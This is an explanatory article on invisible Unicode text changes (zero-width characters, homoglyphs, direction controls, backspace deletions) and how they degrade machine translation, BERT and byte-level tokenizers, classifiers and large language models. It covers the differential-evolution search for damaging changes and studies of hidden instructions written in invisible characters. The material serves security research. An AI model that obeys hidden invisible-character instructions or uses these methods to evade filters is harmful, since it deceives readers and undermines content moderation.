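# How invisible text changes affect machine translation, toxic-content filters, search engines and model running time

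## What is an imperceptible text perturbation?

An imperceptible perturbation is a change to a text's stored characters that a reader does not notice in the displayed text. For example, replacing a Latin a in *paypal* with a Cyrillic а leaves the word looking the same in most fonts but changes the stored string. Programs that translate, filter or search text work on the stored string, so such a change can alter their output. Since 2021, security researchers have studied these changes as a way to attack language software. An attacker may want to spoil a translation, get abuse past a filter, hide a page from a search engine or make a model run longer than it should.

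### From stored bytes to a picture

A computer stores text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, describes how a program displays those bytes as readable text. The program first interprets the bytes as code points, the numbers that Unicode, the common character standard, assigns to characters. The code point for the Latin letter a is U+0061, where "U+" is a prefix and 0061 is the number in base 16. The program then looks up each character and carries out any control characters, which give instructions such as "start a new line". Finally, it draws a glyph, the shape supplied by the chosen font, for each character that has one.

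Unicode has room for 1,114,112 code points. The Unicode Consortium (2026) reports in *Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0* that it has encoded 172,808 characters so far. UTF-8, the usual way of writing code points as bytes, uses one byte for a basic English letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for a zero-width space, a character that displays as nothing. The word *cat* in plain Latin letters is therefore three bytes long. Replacing the *a* with a Cyrillic а makes it four bytes, and adding a zero-width space inside the original word makes it six. All three strings normally look the same on screen. A person sees the text only after a program has drawn it, but a translation model or search index usually receives it before then.

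This overlap follows from the design of Unicode. According to the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the standard encodes characters and leaves their drawn shapes, called glyphs, to font makers. A font may therefore draw two characters alike, and some characters have no shape to draw. Even in ordinary writing, the same letter can be encoded in two ways. The letter Ü may be a single code point, U+00DC, or a plain U followed by a separate code point for the two dots. The consortium declares these two spellings equivalent and publishes rules for converting one into the other. It does not declare the Latin o and the Cyrillic о equivalent, since they are letters of different alphabets, so two strings that differ only in those letters remain different after a program correctly applies the rules.

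### The four classes

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) uses four classes of change. Each stored string in the table below displays as *cat* if the program handles the special characters as an attacker wants.

| Class | Displayed | Stored, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | cat | c, U+200B (zero-width space), a, t |
| Homoglyph | cat | c, U+0430 (Cyrillic а), t |
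| Reordering | cat | U+202E (right-to-left override), t, a, c |
| Deletion | cat | c, a, x, U+0008 (backspace), t |

An invisible character is a valid character that displays as nothing and takes no width. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* describes several that are necessary in ordinary writing. The zero-width space marks where a line may break in Thai, Khmer and other scripts written without visible spaces between words. Persian writers sometimes insert a zero-width non-joiner to separate two neighbouring letters that the Arabic script would otherwise join. Writers can use the zero-width joiner to request a closer connection. In Indic scripts, the same two characters select between different forms of a consonant. A non-joiner can therefore change how Persian text looks, but it usually makes no visible difference between two English letters.

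A homoglyph is a character that looks identical or nearly identical to another character. The Unicode Consortium's example is the Latin o, the Cyrillic о and the Greek omicron. It keeps them separate because they belong to three scripts and because many older character sets already distinguished them. Another reason to keep lookalikes separate is conversion between upper and lower case. Latin B, Greek Β and Cyrillic В look the same, but their lower-case forms are b, β and в, so if Unicode had merged the capitals, no program could reliably convert them to lower case. The consortium gives this reason for keeping separate three capitals that all look like a D with a bar through it.

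Reorderings exploit Unicode's support for mixing scripts that run in different directions. English runs from left to right and Arabic from right to left, so an Arabic newspaper that quotes an English phrase may need both on one line. Unicode stores text in logical order, roughly the order in which a person types it, and an algorithm works out the display order from the characters' built-in directions. When those directions don't settle the order, a writer can add invisible direction controls that set it explicitly. An attacker can use these controls to store characters in one order and display them in another. In one of Boucher's examples, the reader sees an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the stored digits are 4321, behind a direction control, and the French translation gave the account as 4321. By nesting the controls, Boucher derives 2ⁿ⁻¹ different stored orders for a string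 of *n* characters, or 512 for a ten-letter word.

A deletion adds a character, then a control character, such as backspace, that removes the first one from the display. These control characters are decades older than Unicode. Engineers designed them for teletypes and punched tape, and American standards of 1963 and 1965 included carriage return, delete and backspace in ASCII, the early character set for English. Unicode keeps 65 control codes to stay compatible with older systems.

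### What counts as imperceptible

Boucher counts a change as imperceptible if a program that follows the standard displays the altered text exactly as it displays the original, or if the display changes so subtly that the average reader, using common fonts, would not notice. For subtle changes, Boucher also allows the use of a computer-vision model or a limit on the difference in pixels instead of a human reader.

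Both grounds depend on a display, and displays differ. The most systematic count of invisible characters is in *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025). The researchers used the characters for a benign purpose, to mark documents so that the owners could later detect whether someone had trained a language model on them. They displayed each of the 235 code points in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file (a table in plain text). They discarded every character that showed a glyph or disturbed the layout, which left 130. An earlier study of zero-width characters, *Fall of Giants* (2021), had listed 24.

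The figure of 130 applies only to the three displays tested, and Li and colleagues warn that invisibility may depend on context. In PDF files, only 20 of the 130 characters both stayed invisible and came out intact when software extracted the text. That was with the font DejaVu Sans, and with Helvetica the number fell to two. The two categories also leave out variation selectors, which are invisible characters that choose between variant forms of the character before them. In version 18.0, the Unicode Consortium added a recommendation that software make non-conformant uses of variation selectors visible, because research had shown that sequences of them can be used to attack AI applications. Where developers follow this advice, some changes that were imperceptible in 2025 will become visible.

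Whether a character is visible depends on the font. No font covers all of Unicode, and a modern English one is unlikely to include Linear B, the script of Mycenaean Greece. Most programs draw an empty box or a question mark for a character that the font lacks, so Boucher does not treat such characters as invisible. A font designer could also draw a visible mark for the zero-width space. Boucher therefore adopts the convention of judging visibility by the glyphs in GNU Unifont, a free font with wide coverage of Unicode. This is reasonable because a few similar fonts dominate everyday computing, but the result depends on those fonts.

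Layout can also reveal an invisible character. A zero-width space permits a line break, so an English word that contains one may split at the end of a line without a hyphen. A non-joiner breaks up ligatures, the joined shapes that some fonts use for pairs such as "fi", though few readers would notice the difference.

Deletions are the weakest of the four classes on this test. Boucher regards them as largely independent of the platform, but the Unicode standard does not guarantee this. It specifies the meaning of ten control codes, which do not include backspace and delete, so the effect of those two depends on the application. A browser can show a box for the backspace and leave the unwanted letter visible without violating the standard. Carriage return is one of the ten, but the standard allows it to mark the start of a new line. Boucher's example, in which "Goodbye World" overwrites "Hello",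 needs a display that returns to the beginning of the same line, as a terminal does. Most systems also do not copy deleted text to the clipboard, so an attacker who relies on deletions generally has to submit the stored characters directly and cannot count on a victim to copy and paste them.

Some homoglyphs match more closely than others. The Latin a and the Cyrillic а are typically indistinguishable, but other pairs are only roughly alike, and a font may draw one letter slightly narrower or lower than its neighbour. Boucher took the pairs from the Unicode Consortium's published tables of confusable characters, so the claim that readers would miss the change rests on those tables. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) tested a related question with actual readers in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*. They replaced letters in English words with characters of similar shape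 and asked 150 online workers which of two altered versions was easier to read. In the test set, where three workers judged each pair, at least two gave the same answer for 92.7% of the pairs. A simple statistical model used only the number of changed letters and how far each replacement was from the original, and its results matched the researchers' own judgement of legibility 56.7% of the time. A word can be legible and still look odd, so the study does not measure what people fail to notice, but it does suggest that a fixed limit on visual difference would be a poor substitute for asking them.

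The definition concerns only sight. A screen reader, which speaks text aloud for blind users, generally works from the stored characters, not their appearance on the screen. A Cyrillic letter inside an English word might change the pronunciation or make the software spell the word out. A perturbation that passes both of Boucher's tests could therefore be obvious to a listener.

### How these changes differ from typos and paraphrases

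Researchers had tried to fool language software with altered text well before 2021, but readers could see the alterations. Misspellings look out of place, synonyms may not fit their sentences, and paraphrases often shift the meaning or read strangely. Text is harder to alter unnoticed than images because it is made of discrete units. Someone attacking an image classifier can adjust thousands of pixels by amounts too small to see, but the smallest visible change to a sentence is a whole letter. Imperceptible perturbations avoid this problem by leaving the visible letters, and therefore the meaning, unchanged.

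How much invisibility matters depends on who is supposed to be deceived. Seth and colleagues point out that people already write hateful posts with substitutes such as "he110" for "hello". Invisibility is convenient here but not necessary, because only the filter has to miss the message. The target can still read it, and the author may not care that it looks odd. The fraudster in the payment example needs the change to be invisible, because a person who noticed anything strange about the account number would stop and check.

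### Integrity and availability attacks

An adversarial example is an input that causes a machine-learning model to give a wrong result. Some methods for finding one need white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's internal workings. A black-box attack requires only the ability to submit text and see the output, which any customer of a commercial translation service has. Boucher assumes black-box access with no limit on the number of attempts.

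Write *f* for the system, *x* for the original text and *p*(*x*) for the perturbed text. Boucher then distinguishes two aims:

- In an integrity attack the perturbation changes the output, so that *f*(*p*(*x*)) ≠ *f*(*x*). In a targeted version the attacker wants one particular output *t*, so that *f*(*p*(*x*)) = *t*.
- In an availability attack the perturbation makes the system slower, so that time(*f*(*p*(*x*))) > time(*f*(*x*)). At sufficient scale this could make a service costly or unusable.

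These conditions are easy to meet. A translation that replaces one good word with another meets the condition for an integrity attack, and a delay of one millisecond meets the condition for an availability attack. Whether an attack does harm depends on the size of its effect, and measuring that takes an experiment.

Experiments also need a perturbation budget, which limits the number of changes an attacker may make to one text. Boucher tested budgets from zero to five. Each invisible character, homoglyph, reordering or deletion counts as one change, although a reordering adds ten characters and a deletion adds two. Boucher argues that a larger budget doesn't make the attack easier to detect, because a hundred invisible characters are no easier to see than one, whereas every extra change to an image raises the risk of detection. This argument is sound for characters that display as nothing,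 but weaker for homoglyphs that match only roughly, because each one gives the reader another chance to notice.

### Origins

These tricks are older than the research on them. The earliest case that Boucher found dates from July 2000, when scammers used the name *paypaI*, with a capital i in place of the final lowercase L, in a .com address to get people to disclose their PayPal passwords. Both letters are ASCII, so the fraud did not need Unicode. Once domain names could contain other scripts, more look-alikes became available, and internet engineers responded with Punycode, a standard that rewrites such names in ASCII. Most browsers now show a PayPal address with Cyrillic letters as an odd string beginning "xn--", which alerts the reader. Punycode does nothing about homoglyphs in ordinary text. It has also created a small problem, because "xn--google" followed by .com looks connected to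 Google but decodes to four Chinese characters that make no sense together.

Scammers used other classes too. Some used direction controls to disguise a file's extension so that malware looked harmless. In 2018, zero-width characters appeared in extortion emails and phishing links. Spam-filter engineers knew about them but did not treat them as a primary concern.

Machine-learning researchers took up the subject in 2021. *Fall of Giants* appeared in April, dealt only with zero-width characters, and described itself as the first work to study their effect on machine learning. *Bad Characters* followed in June. In it, Boucher and colleagues combined invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions in one framework, and tested all four on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google and on open-source models from Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face. Boucher later called these the first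 attacks on modern language models that were imperceptible and preserved the text's meaning. Because *Fall of Giants* came earlier, that claim is safest when applied to the four classes together.

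## Why do language models misread text that looks normal?

A language model works on numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first converts the text. It cuts the stored text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single bytes, and looks up each one's number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model then replaces each number with an embedding, a list of values it learned for that token in training. None of these steps uses the text's appearance on screen, so two strings that look alike can produce different tokens and give the model different values to start from. *Fall of Giants* attributes the damage to this stage, which it calls indexing.

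How much damage a hidden change does depends on the tokenizer's design. The sentence "The cat sat" comes out differently in three common designs.

### Whole words and the unknown token

The simplest tokenizer splits text at spaces and looks up whole words. Suppose a toy vocabulary gives *the* the number 1, *cat* 2 and *sat* 3, and uses 0, the unknown token, for anything else. The sentence *the cat sat* becomes 1, 2, 3. With a zero-width space inside *cat*, the word no longer matches its entry and the sentence becomes 1, 0, 3. A Cyrillic а, a direction control with reversed letters, or an extra letter and a backspace would have the same effect. Because *dog*, *bank* and typing errors also become 0, the model can use only the neighbouring words to infer the missing one.

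According to Boucher and colleagues, an invisible character between two words can add an unknown token while leaving both words intact, and one inside a word can also split it into shorter words. A word with a homoglyph might have its own entry in the model's vocabulary if the odd spelling occurred in the training text, but the model will have learned its embedding from few examples. The researchers also expect unknown tokens to affect how a model processes the surrounding words, because modern models weigh every token against the others. That would explain how one hidden character can disrupt a whole sentence, but they did not test this explanation.

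### BERT's cleaning step

A list of whole words fails on any word it doesn't include, so developers turned to tokenizers that build rare words from smaller pieces. Google used one of these, WordPiece, in BERT, a model it released in 2018. Many text classifiers are based on BERT.

BERT's tokenizer cleans the text before cutting it up. In the code from Google (2018), the cleaning step deletes every character in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories except the tab, the new line and the carriage return, which it turns into ordinary spaces. The zero-width space, joiner and non-joiner are all format characters, and so are the direction controls. Backspace is a control character. The step therefore removes all the special characters used in three of the four classes, but it protects the text against only one of them:

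- With an invisible character, cleaning restores *cat* exactly, and the attack has no effect.
- With a reordering, the direction controls disappear but the letters stay in their stored order, so the model receives *tac*.
- With a deletion, the backspace disappears and the letter it was hiding stays, so the model receives *caxt*.
- With a homoglyph, nothing changes, because a Cyrillic а is a letter like any other.

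For reorderings and deletions, cleaning removes the control characters that would have revealed the tampering and leaves an ordinary typing error that the reader never saw. It can also leave a valid word with a different meaning. If an attacker stores *saw* behind a direction control so that it displays as *was*, BERT's tokenizer passes on *saw*. The reversed account number in the earlier payment example would come through in the same way.

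After cleaning, WordPiece splits each word by taking the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then repeating this with what is left. The code from Hugging Face (2018), a company that distributes open models, gives the example *unaffable*, which becomes *un*, *##aff* and *##able*, where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. For *cat* with a Cyrillic а, the tokenizer finds no entry for the whole word and falls back on *c*. If the vocabulary contains the Cyrillic letter as a continuing piece, the tokenizer splits the word into three fragments. If it doesn't, the tokenizer discards the pieces it has already found and replaces the entire word, however long, with the unknown token.

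The details vary between copies of this tokenizer. Hugging Face's *Normalizers* mentions only the removal of control characters and the replacement of white space, so developers might not realize that cleaning removes format characters too. It also describes cleaning as optional, though on by default. A newer version of the code, in Docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2*, also removes unassigned and private-use code points. Variation selectors are neither control nor format characters, so they survive the cleaning step. The versions of BERT that ignore capital letters usually remove them anyway, because their tokenizer strips accents and Unicode puts variation selectors in the same category as accents. The versions that keep capitals normally let them through. Whether a BERT system is exposed to a particular character therefore depends on its exact version and settings.

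### Byte-level encoding

Byte-level tokenizers do not need an unknown token, because a vocabulary that includes all 256 possible byte values can represent any string. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, represents each byte with a printable character, according to the documentation of the OCaml tokenizer library *brot*. To avoid working byte by byte, developers run a program that finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a large sample of text, merges it into a new token and repeats this many thousands of times. A common word such as *cat* becomes one token, while rare strings stay split into several. Many current large language models use this method, while others use bytes only for characters missing from their vocabulary.

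In bytes, *cat* is 99, 97, 116. Adding a zero-width space after the *c* makes it 99, 226, 128, 139, 97, 116. The token for *cat* no longer matches because three other bytes separate the *c* from the *at*, so the tokenizer may produce *c*, one to three tokens for the invisible character, and then *at*. Replacing the *a* with a Cyrillic а makes the bytes 99, 208, 176, 116, and the middle letter takes one or two tokens. The number of tokens for each of these characters depends on how often it appeared in the sample developers used to build the vocabulary. Extra tokens can also make the model run longer, which a later section covers.

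The table shows what each design typically passes to the model for the word *cat*.

| Change | Whole-word vocabulary | BERT's WordPiece | Byte-level encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *cat* | *cat* | *cat* |
| Invisible character | unknown token | *cat* | *c*, one to three tokens, *at* |
| Homoglyph | unknown token | fragments, or unknown token | *c*, one or two tokens, *t* |
| Reordering | unknown token | *tac*, usually in fragments | tokens for the control, then *tac* |
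| Deletion | unknown token | *caxt*, in fragments | *cax*, a backspace, *t* |

Byte-level encoding preserves all the information in the text, whereas no model can recover a word from an unknown token. A model that receives *c*, a zero-width space and *at* can therefore work out that the word is *cat*, but only if it has learned to, and ordinary training text contains few English words with zero-width spaces inside them. RoBERTa, Facebook's successor to BERT, uses GPT-2's byte-level scheme, and Boucher and colleagues found that invisible characters reduced its accuracy. The same characters had no effect on two models from the BERT family. The researchers suggested that those models might have met such characters in training or that their tokenizers ignored them. BERT's code supports the second explanation, which suggests that a crude filter from 2018 handled invisible characters better than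 RoBERTa's byte-level vocabulary did.

### How an attacker finds a damaging change

Even a short text can be changed in a huge number of ways, and some changes do far more harm than others. An attacker with only black-box access has to try some changes, compare the outputs and build on the most harmful ones.

To do this automatically, the attacker needs a score for each attempt. Boucher and colleagues use the Levenshtein distance, also known as edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, removals and replacements that turn one string into another. *Cat* and *cart* are at distance 1. Write *d* for this distance and, as before, *f* for the system, *x* for the original text, *p*(*x*) for the perturbed text and *t* for a wanted output. The search then has one of three objectives:

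- to spoil the output, maximize *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*p*(*x*)));
- to get the output *t*, minimize *d*(*t*, *f*(*p*(*x*)));
- to slow the system down, maximize time(*f*(*p*(*x*))).

Edit distance is a rough measure of harm, because it is high for a translation that uses different but equally good words and low for one that only drops the word "not". An attacker targeting a classifier can instead use the probability of a label, if the system reveals it. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a paper on attacks against automated fact-checking, does this with a BERT classifier, minimizing the model's score for the correct answer. The search often altered the words on which the claim depended, such as names and main verbs, without being told which words those were. The paper attributes the effect to characters outside the model's vocabulary. If the experiments used BERT's standard cleaning step, that explanation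 can apply only to the homoglyphs, because the step deletes the invisible and control characters first.

Both papers use differential evolution, a search method that Rainer Storn and Kenneth Price published in 1997. It keeps a group of candidate solutions, each a list of numbers, and makes new candidates from the differences between existing ones. Here the numbers encode where each change goes and which character it uses.

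Take the simplest case, in which the attacker may put one invisible character into a sentence of 20 letters. Each candidate is then a single number, the position. Suppose that the group consists of positions 3, 8, 10 and 16, and that the attacker has run the model on all four and found that the outputs differ from the original by 2, 5, 7 and 4 characters. To challenge the candidate at position 3, the method takes the other three in random order, say *a* = 10, *b* = 16 and *c* = 8, and computes

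*a* + *w*(*b* − *c*),

where *w* is a fixed weight. With *w* = 0.5, the result is 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 14. The attacker puts the character at position 14 and runs the model again. If the output now differs by 9 characters, position 14 replaces position 3, because 9 is more than 2. If it differs by only 1, position 3 stays. The method challenges every candidate in this way and then starts another round. When a candidate contains several numbers, the new version takes some from the formula and keeps the rest from the old one.

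Boucher and colleagues print the formula with *b* − *b* in place of *b* − *c*, which must be a slip because the difference would always be zero. In the example, the challenger would be 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 10, a copy of an existing candidate, and the search could never reach a position that was not in the group at the start. Their printed algorithm also keeps the candidate with the larger score even when the aim is to get close to a target, although their text correctly says that the attacker minimizes that distance.

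The method works best when good solutions lie near each other, which is doubtful for text. A change at position 14 may do great damage while the same change at position 15 does none, if a word ends between them. But the search can be simple, because randomly placed changes often succeed on the first or second try, particularly against classifiers, which have only a few possible answers. Boucher and colleagues used a few dozen candidates and at most ten rounds, or about 350 runs of the model for each text, so an attacker who uses this method has to send the operator hundreds of nearly identical texts. The researchers regard their results as a lower bound, because a longer search could find more harmful changes.

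### Why budgets are not comparable across classes

One unit of the budget changes a different amount of text in each class, from replacing a single letter to adding ten characters for a reordering. A reordering swaps two neighbouring letters and surrounds them with ten direction controls, which make them display in the right order wherever they appear in the text. The next table gives the totals for a budget of five, with bytes counted in UTF-8.

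| Class | Characters added | Bytes added | What BERT's cleaning leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | 5 | 15 | nothing |
| Homoglyph | 0 | 5 (Cyrillic for Latin) | 5 foreign letters |
| Deletion | 10 | 10 | 5 extra letters |
| Reordering | 50 | 150 | up to 5 swapped pairs |

For the same number of changes, a reordering attack adds ten times as many characters as an invisible-character attack. If reorderings do more damage to a byte-level model, the reason may be that they add more characters. Such a result would show that reorderings do more damage per change, but not that they do more per character. The extra characters don't matter for a BERT model, because its tokenizer discards the control characters. Comparing classes of attack within one experiment is therefore little help in predicting what would happen with a different tokenizer.

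### Results on other language tasks

Boucher and colleagues ran targeted attacks on three tasks besides translation and moderation. They chose a label and searched for hidden changes that made the model output it.

Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence is "Oh, what a fool I feel!" and the second is "I am beyond proud." A version of RoBERTa assigned the unaltered pair a 99.8% probability of contradiction. Adding five zero-width spaces lowered this to 0.3%. In an untargeted test on 500 inputs, a single change sharply reduced accuracy. In a targeted test on 100 inputs, the researchers tried to make the model produce each of the three labels for every input. With up to five changes per input, the most effective type of change succeeded in 80.0% of attempts.

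That figure includes cases where the target label was already the correct one. With three possible labels, this happens about a third of the time, and an accurate model would give the target label without any attack. If the attack never failed in those cases, it succeeded in about 70% of the rest, which is still a high rate for changes that no reader can see.

The researchers then repeated the test without access to the model's probabilities, so the search received only the chosen label. With five changes allowed, the attack's success rate fell from 80.0% to 79.6%. This suggests that hiding the probabilities, an obvious precaution for the operator of a commercial service, gives almost no protection against an attacker who can make five changes. It slightly hindered attacks limited to fewer changes.

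The second task was named entity recognition, in which a model marks the names in a text as people, organizations, places or other things. The target was a BERT model, then the default for this task on Hugging Face. Attacks succeeded in up to 90.2% of cases at a budget of five, but an attack counted as a success if even one token anywhere in the output received the wanted label. A sentence that already contained a person's name could therefore count as a success for the label "person" without any attack, so the 90.2% isn't comparable to the entailment figure.

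The third test was sentiment analysis with DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, which sorted short texts into six emotions. The success rate reached 79.2%. With six labels, an accurate model would give the target label without an attack only about one time in six, so this is a stronger result than the 80.0% for entailment. Invisible characters had no effect on either BERT-type model, so the success came from the other three classes of text change.

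Boucher and colleagues also compared their attacks with five older ones that make visible changes. *TextBugger* and *DeepWordBug* introduce small misspellings, *Probability Weighted Word Saliency* substitutes synonyms, and the other two are versions of a genetic search for replacement words. All the attacks targeted the RoBERTa entailment model. With a budget of ten, the imperceptible changes were about as effective as the visible ones. This shows that an attacker loses little effectiveness by staying invisible, but it cannot rank the methods, because a misspelling, a synonym and a group of ten direction controls are not equivalent units.

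These experiments used models trained for one task each. The results show that the weakness extends beyond translation, but most of the models are small by today's standards, and all date from 2021 or earlier.

### Do large language models notice?

Large language models are trained on far more text, including source code, web pages and discussions of Unicode, and they use context more effectively. Both differences could help them cope with odd characters.

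In an early test, reported in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024) gave three OpenAI models 300 short programs, each with an accurate description, and asked whether the two matched. The right answer was always "Yes", and the models always gave it for the clean programs. The researchers then altered between 20% and 100% of each program, far more than the handful of changes in the earlier experiments. With 20% altered, the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was right in 60% of cases for deletions and 87% for homoglyphs. With 100% altered, it was right in 15% and 68%. The homoglyph results make the model look more robust than it is, because the percentage altered counts only characters that have a lookalike.

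GPT-4o, the newest of the three, did much worse by this measure. It answered "Yes" to between 10 and 15 of 1,500 altered programs in each class, regardless of the amount of alteration. Wen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added a safeguard that detects special characters, but they concede that their design cannot show why the model answered "No". A simpler possibility is that the model read the code too literally. Most of the altered programs would probably not run, so "No" is a defensible reply to the question. The test included no pair for which "No" was the expected answer, so it cannot show whether the model read the code too literally or misread it.

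In a later, more direct test, described in *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods*, Hellmeier (2025) hid a short message in a passage of dummy Latin by ten methods, which used zero-width characters, unusual spaces or homoglyphs. Hellmeier then asked six models whether each version contained a watermark. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right about all ten and about the unmarked original. Claude Sonnet 4 missed one, a method that replaces ordinary spaces with similar-looking ones. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and the small European model Teuken 7B did considerably worse.

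The best models of 2025 could thus detect that something was hidden, which would be impossible if their tokenizers had removed the characters. Reading the message was harder. No model recovered the complete message exactly when given only the name of the method, but GPT-5 did so for five of the ten methods when also given the source code. The detection test was limited because it used one passage with a single clean version for comparison, and the question specified what to look for. A model that can find hidden characters on request may still miss them when asked to summarize an email.

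*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, would follow instructions hidden in trivia questions. The instructions were written in invisible characters and told the model to give a different answer. With no tools and no hint about the hidden text, the models gave the hidden answer in at most 1.1% of cases. When they could run code but still had no hint, they gave it in 0% to 11% of cases. When they could run code and the prompt explained how to decode the characters, the rate rose to 98% or more for the most susceptible combinations.

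Someone who controls only a web page or a document normally can't add such an explanation to the prompt, so the low figures describe the more common danger. But they measure only how often models followed the hidden text, and a reply that contained neither answer counted as not following it. A model could ignore the hidden instruction every time and still answer the visible question less accurately because of the invisible characters. The models from the two companies also responded to different kinds of invisible character. Graves suspects this is because their tokenizers or training data differ, but did not inspect either.

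Teachers who wanted to stop students from pasting homework into chatbots provide the clearest example of a capable model misreading altered text (Alexander, Juneja and colleagues, 2026, *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*). Simply replacing characters with lookalikes failed at first. ChatGPT and Gemini answered a well-known exercise about rational and irrational numbers even when the researchers had replaced nearly every character and people found it hard to read. When the researchers left out the essential word "rational", the models put it back without comment. The exercise appears in textbooks and on many websites, and the researchers think the models had in effect memorized it.

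Alexander and colleagues then exploited this strength by changing the exercise to ask about the product of 7*x* and *y* instead of *x* and *y*. They wrote the 7 with a homoglyph that the models did not recognize when asked about it. ChatGPT dropped the 7 and proved the familiar statement about *xy*. Its conclusion was also true of the altered exercise, but the proof was about the wrong product. They report that a few such changes worked on all the questions they used. They chose homoglyphs that the models had failed to recognize, so the result does not show how often an arbitrary lookalike would work. They also required only that the characters be easy to read, so a person might still notice the change.

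The experiment suggests that large language models often get past hidden changes by filling in what the text would normally say. This works for common words and famous exercises, but not for an account number, a dose or an unfamiliar name, because the surrounding text does not determine what those characters should be.

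## How badly does machine translation suffer?

A hidden change can damage a translation in more ways than it can a label, because any word of the output may be wrong. In tests from 2021, a single hidden change lowered the quality of translations from an open Facebook model, and a few more left some sentences unrecognizable. Commercial translators from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft also made errors, though some were affected much less than others. Researchers do not seem to have repeated these tests on translators built on large language models, so the results describe an older generation of systems.

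### How BLEU scores a translation

Most of the results use BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy". It compares a machine's translation with a reference, usually one written by a human translator. It counts how many of the output's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words also occur in the reference. A repeated word earns credit only as often as it occurs there, so an output of *the the the* scores badly. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the four shares of matches, then

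BLEU = *B* × ⁴√(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄).

*B* is a penalty for short outputs. If the output has *c* words and the reference has *r*, *B* is e^(1 − *r*/*c*) when *r* > *c* and 1 otherwise. The score lies between 0 and 1, but many researchers multiply it by 100. They normally add up the matches over a whole test set before calculating the score.

Suppose the reference is *Please send the money to account number 1234*. The table shows two outputs that each get one word wrong.

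| Output | Single words | Pairs | Triples | Runs of four | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please send the money to account number 4321 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 5 | 84 |
| Please send the cash to account number 1234 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 50 |

BLEU falls 16 points for the wrong account number and 50 for the harmless synonym, because it gives every word the same weight and a mismatch in the middle of a sentence breaks more runs of matching words than one at the end. *DEMETR* (2022) uses similar pairs to test translation scores. It introduces one controlled error into a translation, such as shuffling the words, and checks whether the score falls. Some newer scores, such as BLEURT, compare the two texts with a neural network instead of counting shared words. BLEU can reveal a collapse in quality over hundreds of sentences, but a small drop may hide a serious mistake.

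### The main experiment

Boucher and colleagues ran their largest translation test on an English-to-French model from Fairseq, Facebook's open-source toolkit for text models. Facebook had trained the model on WMT14, a public collection of translated texts. The researchers took 500 sentences from the WMT14 test set, which includes reference translations. For each sentence, they searched for the most damaging changes of each class, with a limit that ranged from zero to five changes.

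The search took 432 seconds per altered sentence on average. At that rate, altering 500 sentences with each of four classes at each of five non-zero budgets takes about 50 days of computing, which the researchers spread over a cluster.

All four classes lowered BLEU, and larger budgets lowered it further. The researchers published the BLEU results for each class only as a line chart, whose scale suggests a score of roughly 35 for the unaltered sentences. Across all the tasks they tested, they write that one change can significantly reduce a model's performance, that three can "functionally" break most models, and that untargeted attacks brought scores close to zero. They released every altered sentence, so others can calculate the exact losses.

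A second chart shows the edit distance between the outputs and the reference translations. This distance rose roughly in line with the budget and was largest for reorderings, which also add the most characters. The chart's scale runs to 600 characters. The edit distance between two texts cannot exceed the length of the longer one, so distances of several hundred characters mean that some outputs were far longer than a normal sentence.

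The search method partly explains this, because maximizing edit distance favours long, rambling text. The search also kept the worst of about 350 attempts per sentence. The experiment therefore measures the harm a determined attacker can do, and a stray zero-width space copied by accident would probably do less on average. The experiment also doesn't measure how often an attacker could get a particular false translation, because the search only maximized the output's distance from the correct one.

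### From plausible errors to gibberish

Boucher gives the translation outputs for one sentence, "And I think about my father", as the number of invisible characters rises. The table describes these outputs in English.

| Invisible characters | BLEU | What the French output means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | And I think about my father. |
| 1 | 19.3 | Roughly: And I think it's the end of the road for my father. |
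| 2 | 12.4 | And I think that worry about my body fat worries him. |
| 3 | 1.9 | One person's soul must not be confused with another's. |
| 4 | 1.9 | Mostly the word "parent", over and over |
| 5 | 0.9 | "And" dozens of times, then a few fragments |

The first two errors probably occurred because hidden characters split words and the model translated the pieces. A hidden character inside *about* separates *a* from *bout*, a French word for "end", and the output contains *un bout de course*. Another inside *father* leaves *fat*, and the output contains *masse adipeuse*, or fat mass.

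The score of 19.3 can be checked by hand. The output is *Et je pense que c'est un bout de course pour mon père*, and the reference is *Et je pense à mon père*. If the full stop counts as a word, the output shares with the reference 6 of its 13 words, 4 of its 12 two-word sequences, 2 of its 11 three-word sequences and none of its 10 four-word sequences. The score is the fourth root of the product of these four fractions, so the last one would make it zero. To avoid this, scoring programs commonly replace the zero count with a small value, such as half a match. The fourth root of 6/13 × 4/12 × 2/11 × 0.5/10 is 0.193, or 19.3 on a 100-point scale.

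The outputs for three and four characters have the same BLEU score, but one error is much harder for a reader to notice. Someone who knows only French could take the sentence about souls for a genuine translation, whereas a long string of "parent" is obviously wrong. People use a translator because they can't read the original, so they have little chance of catching an error that reads well.

Homoglyphs can also produce fluent errors. Boucher replaced three letters in "I just can't believe where she was" with lookalikes, and the French translation meant that the speaker could not underestimate the place where the scribe was. A stray *e* at the end was the only sign of a technical problem.

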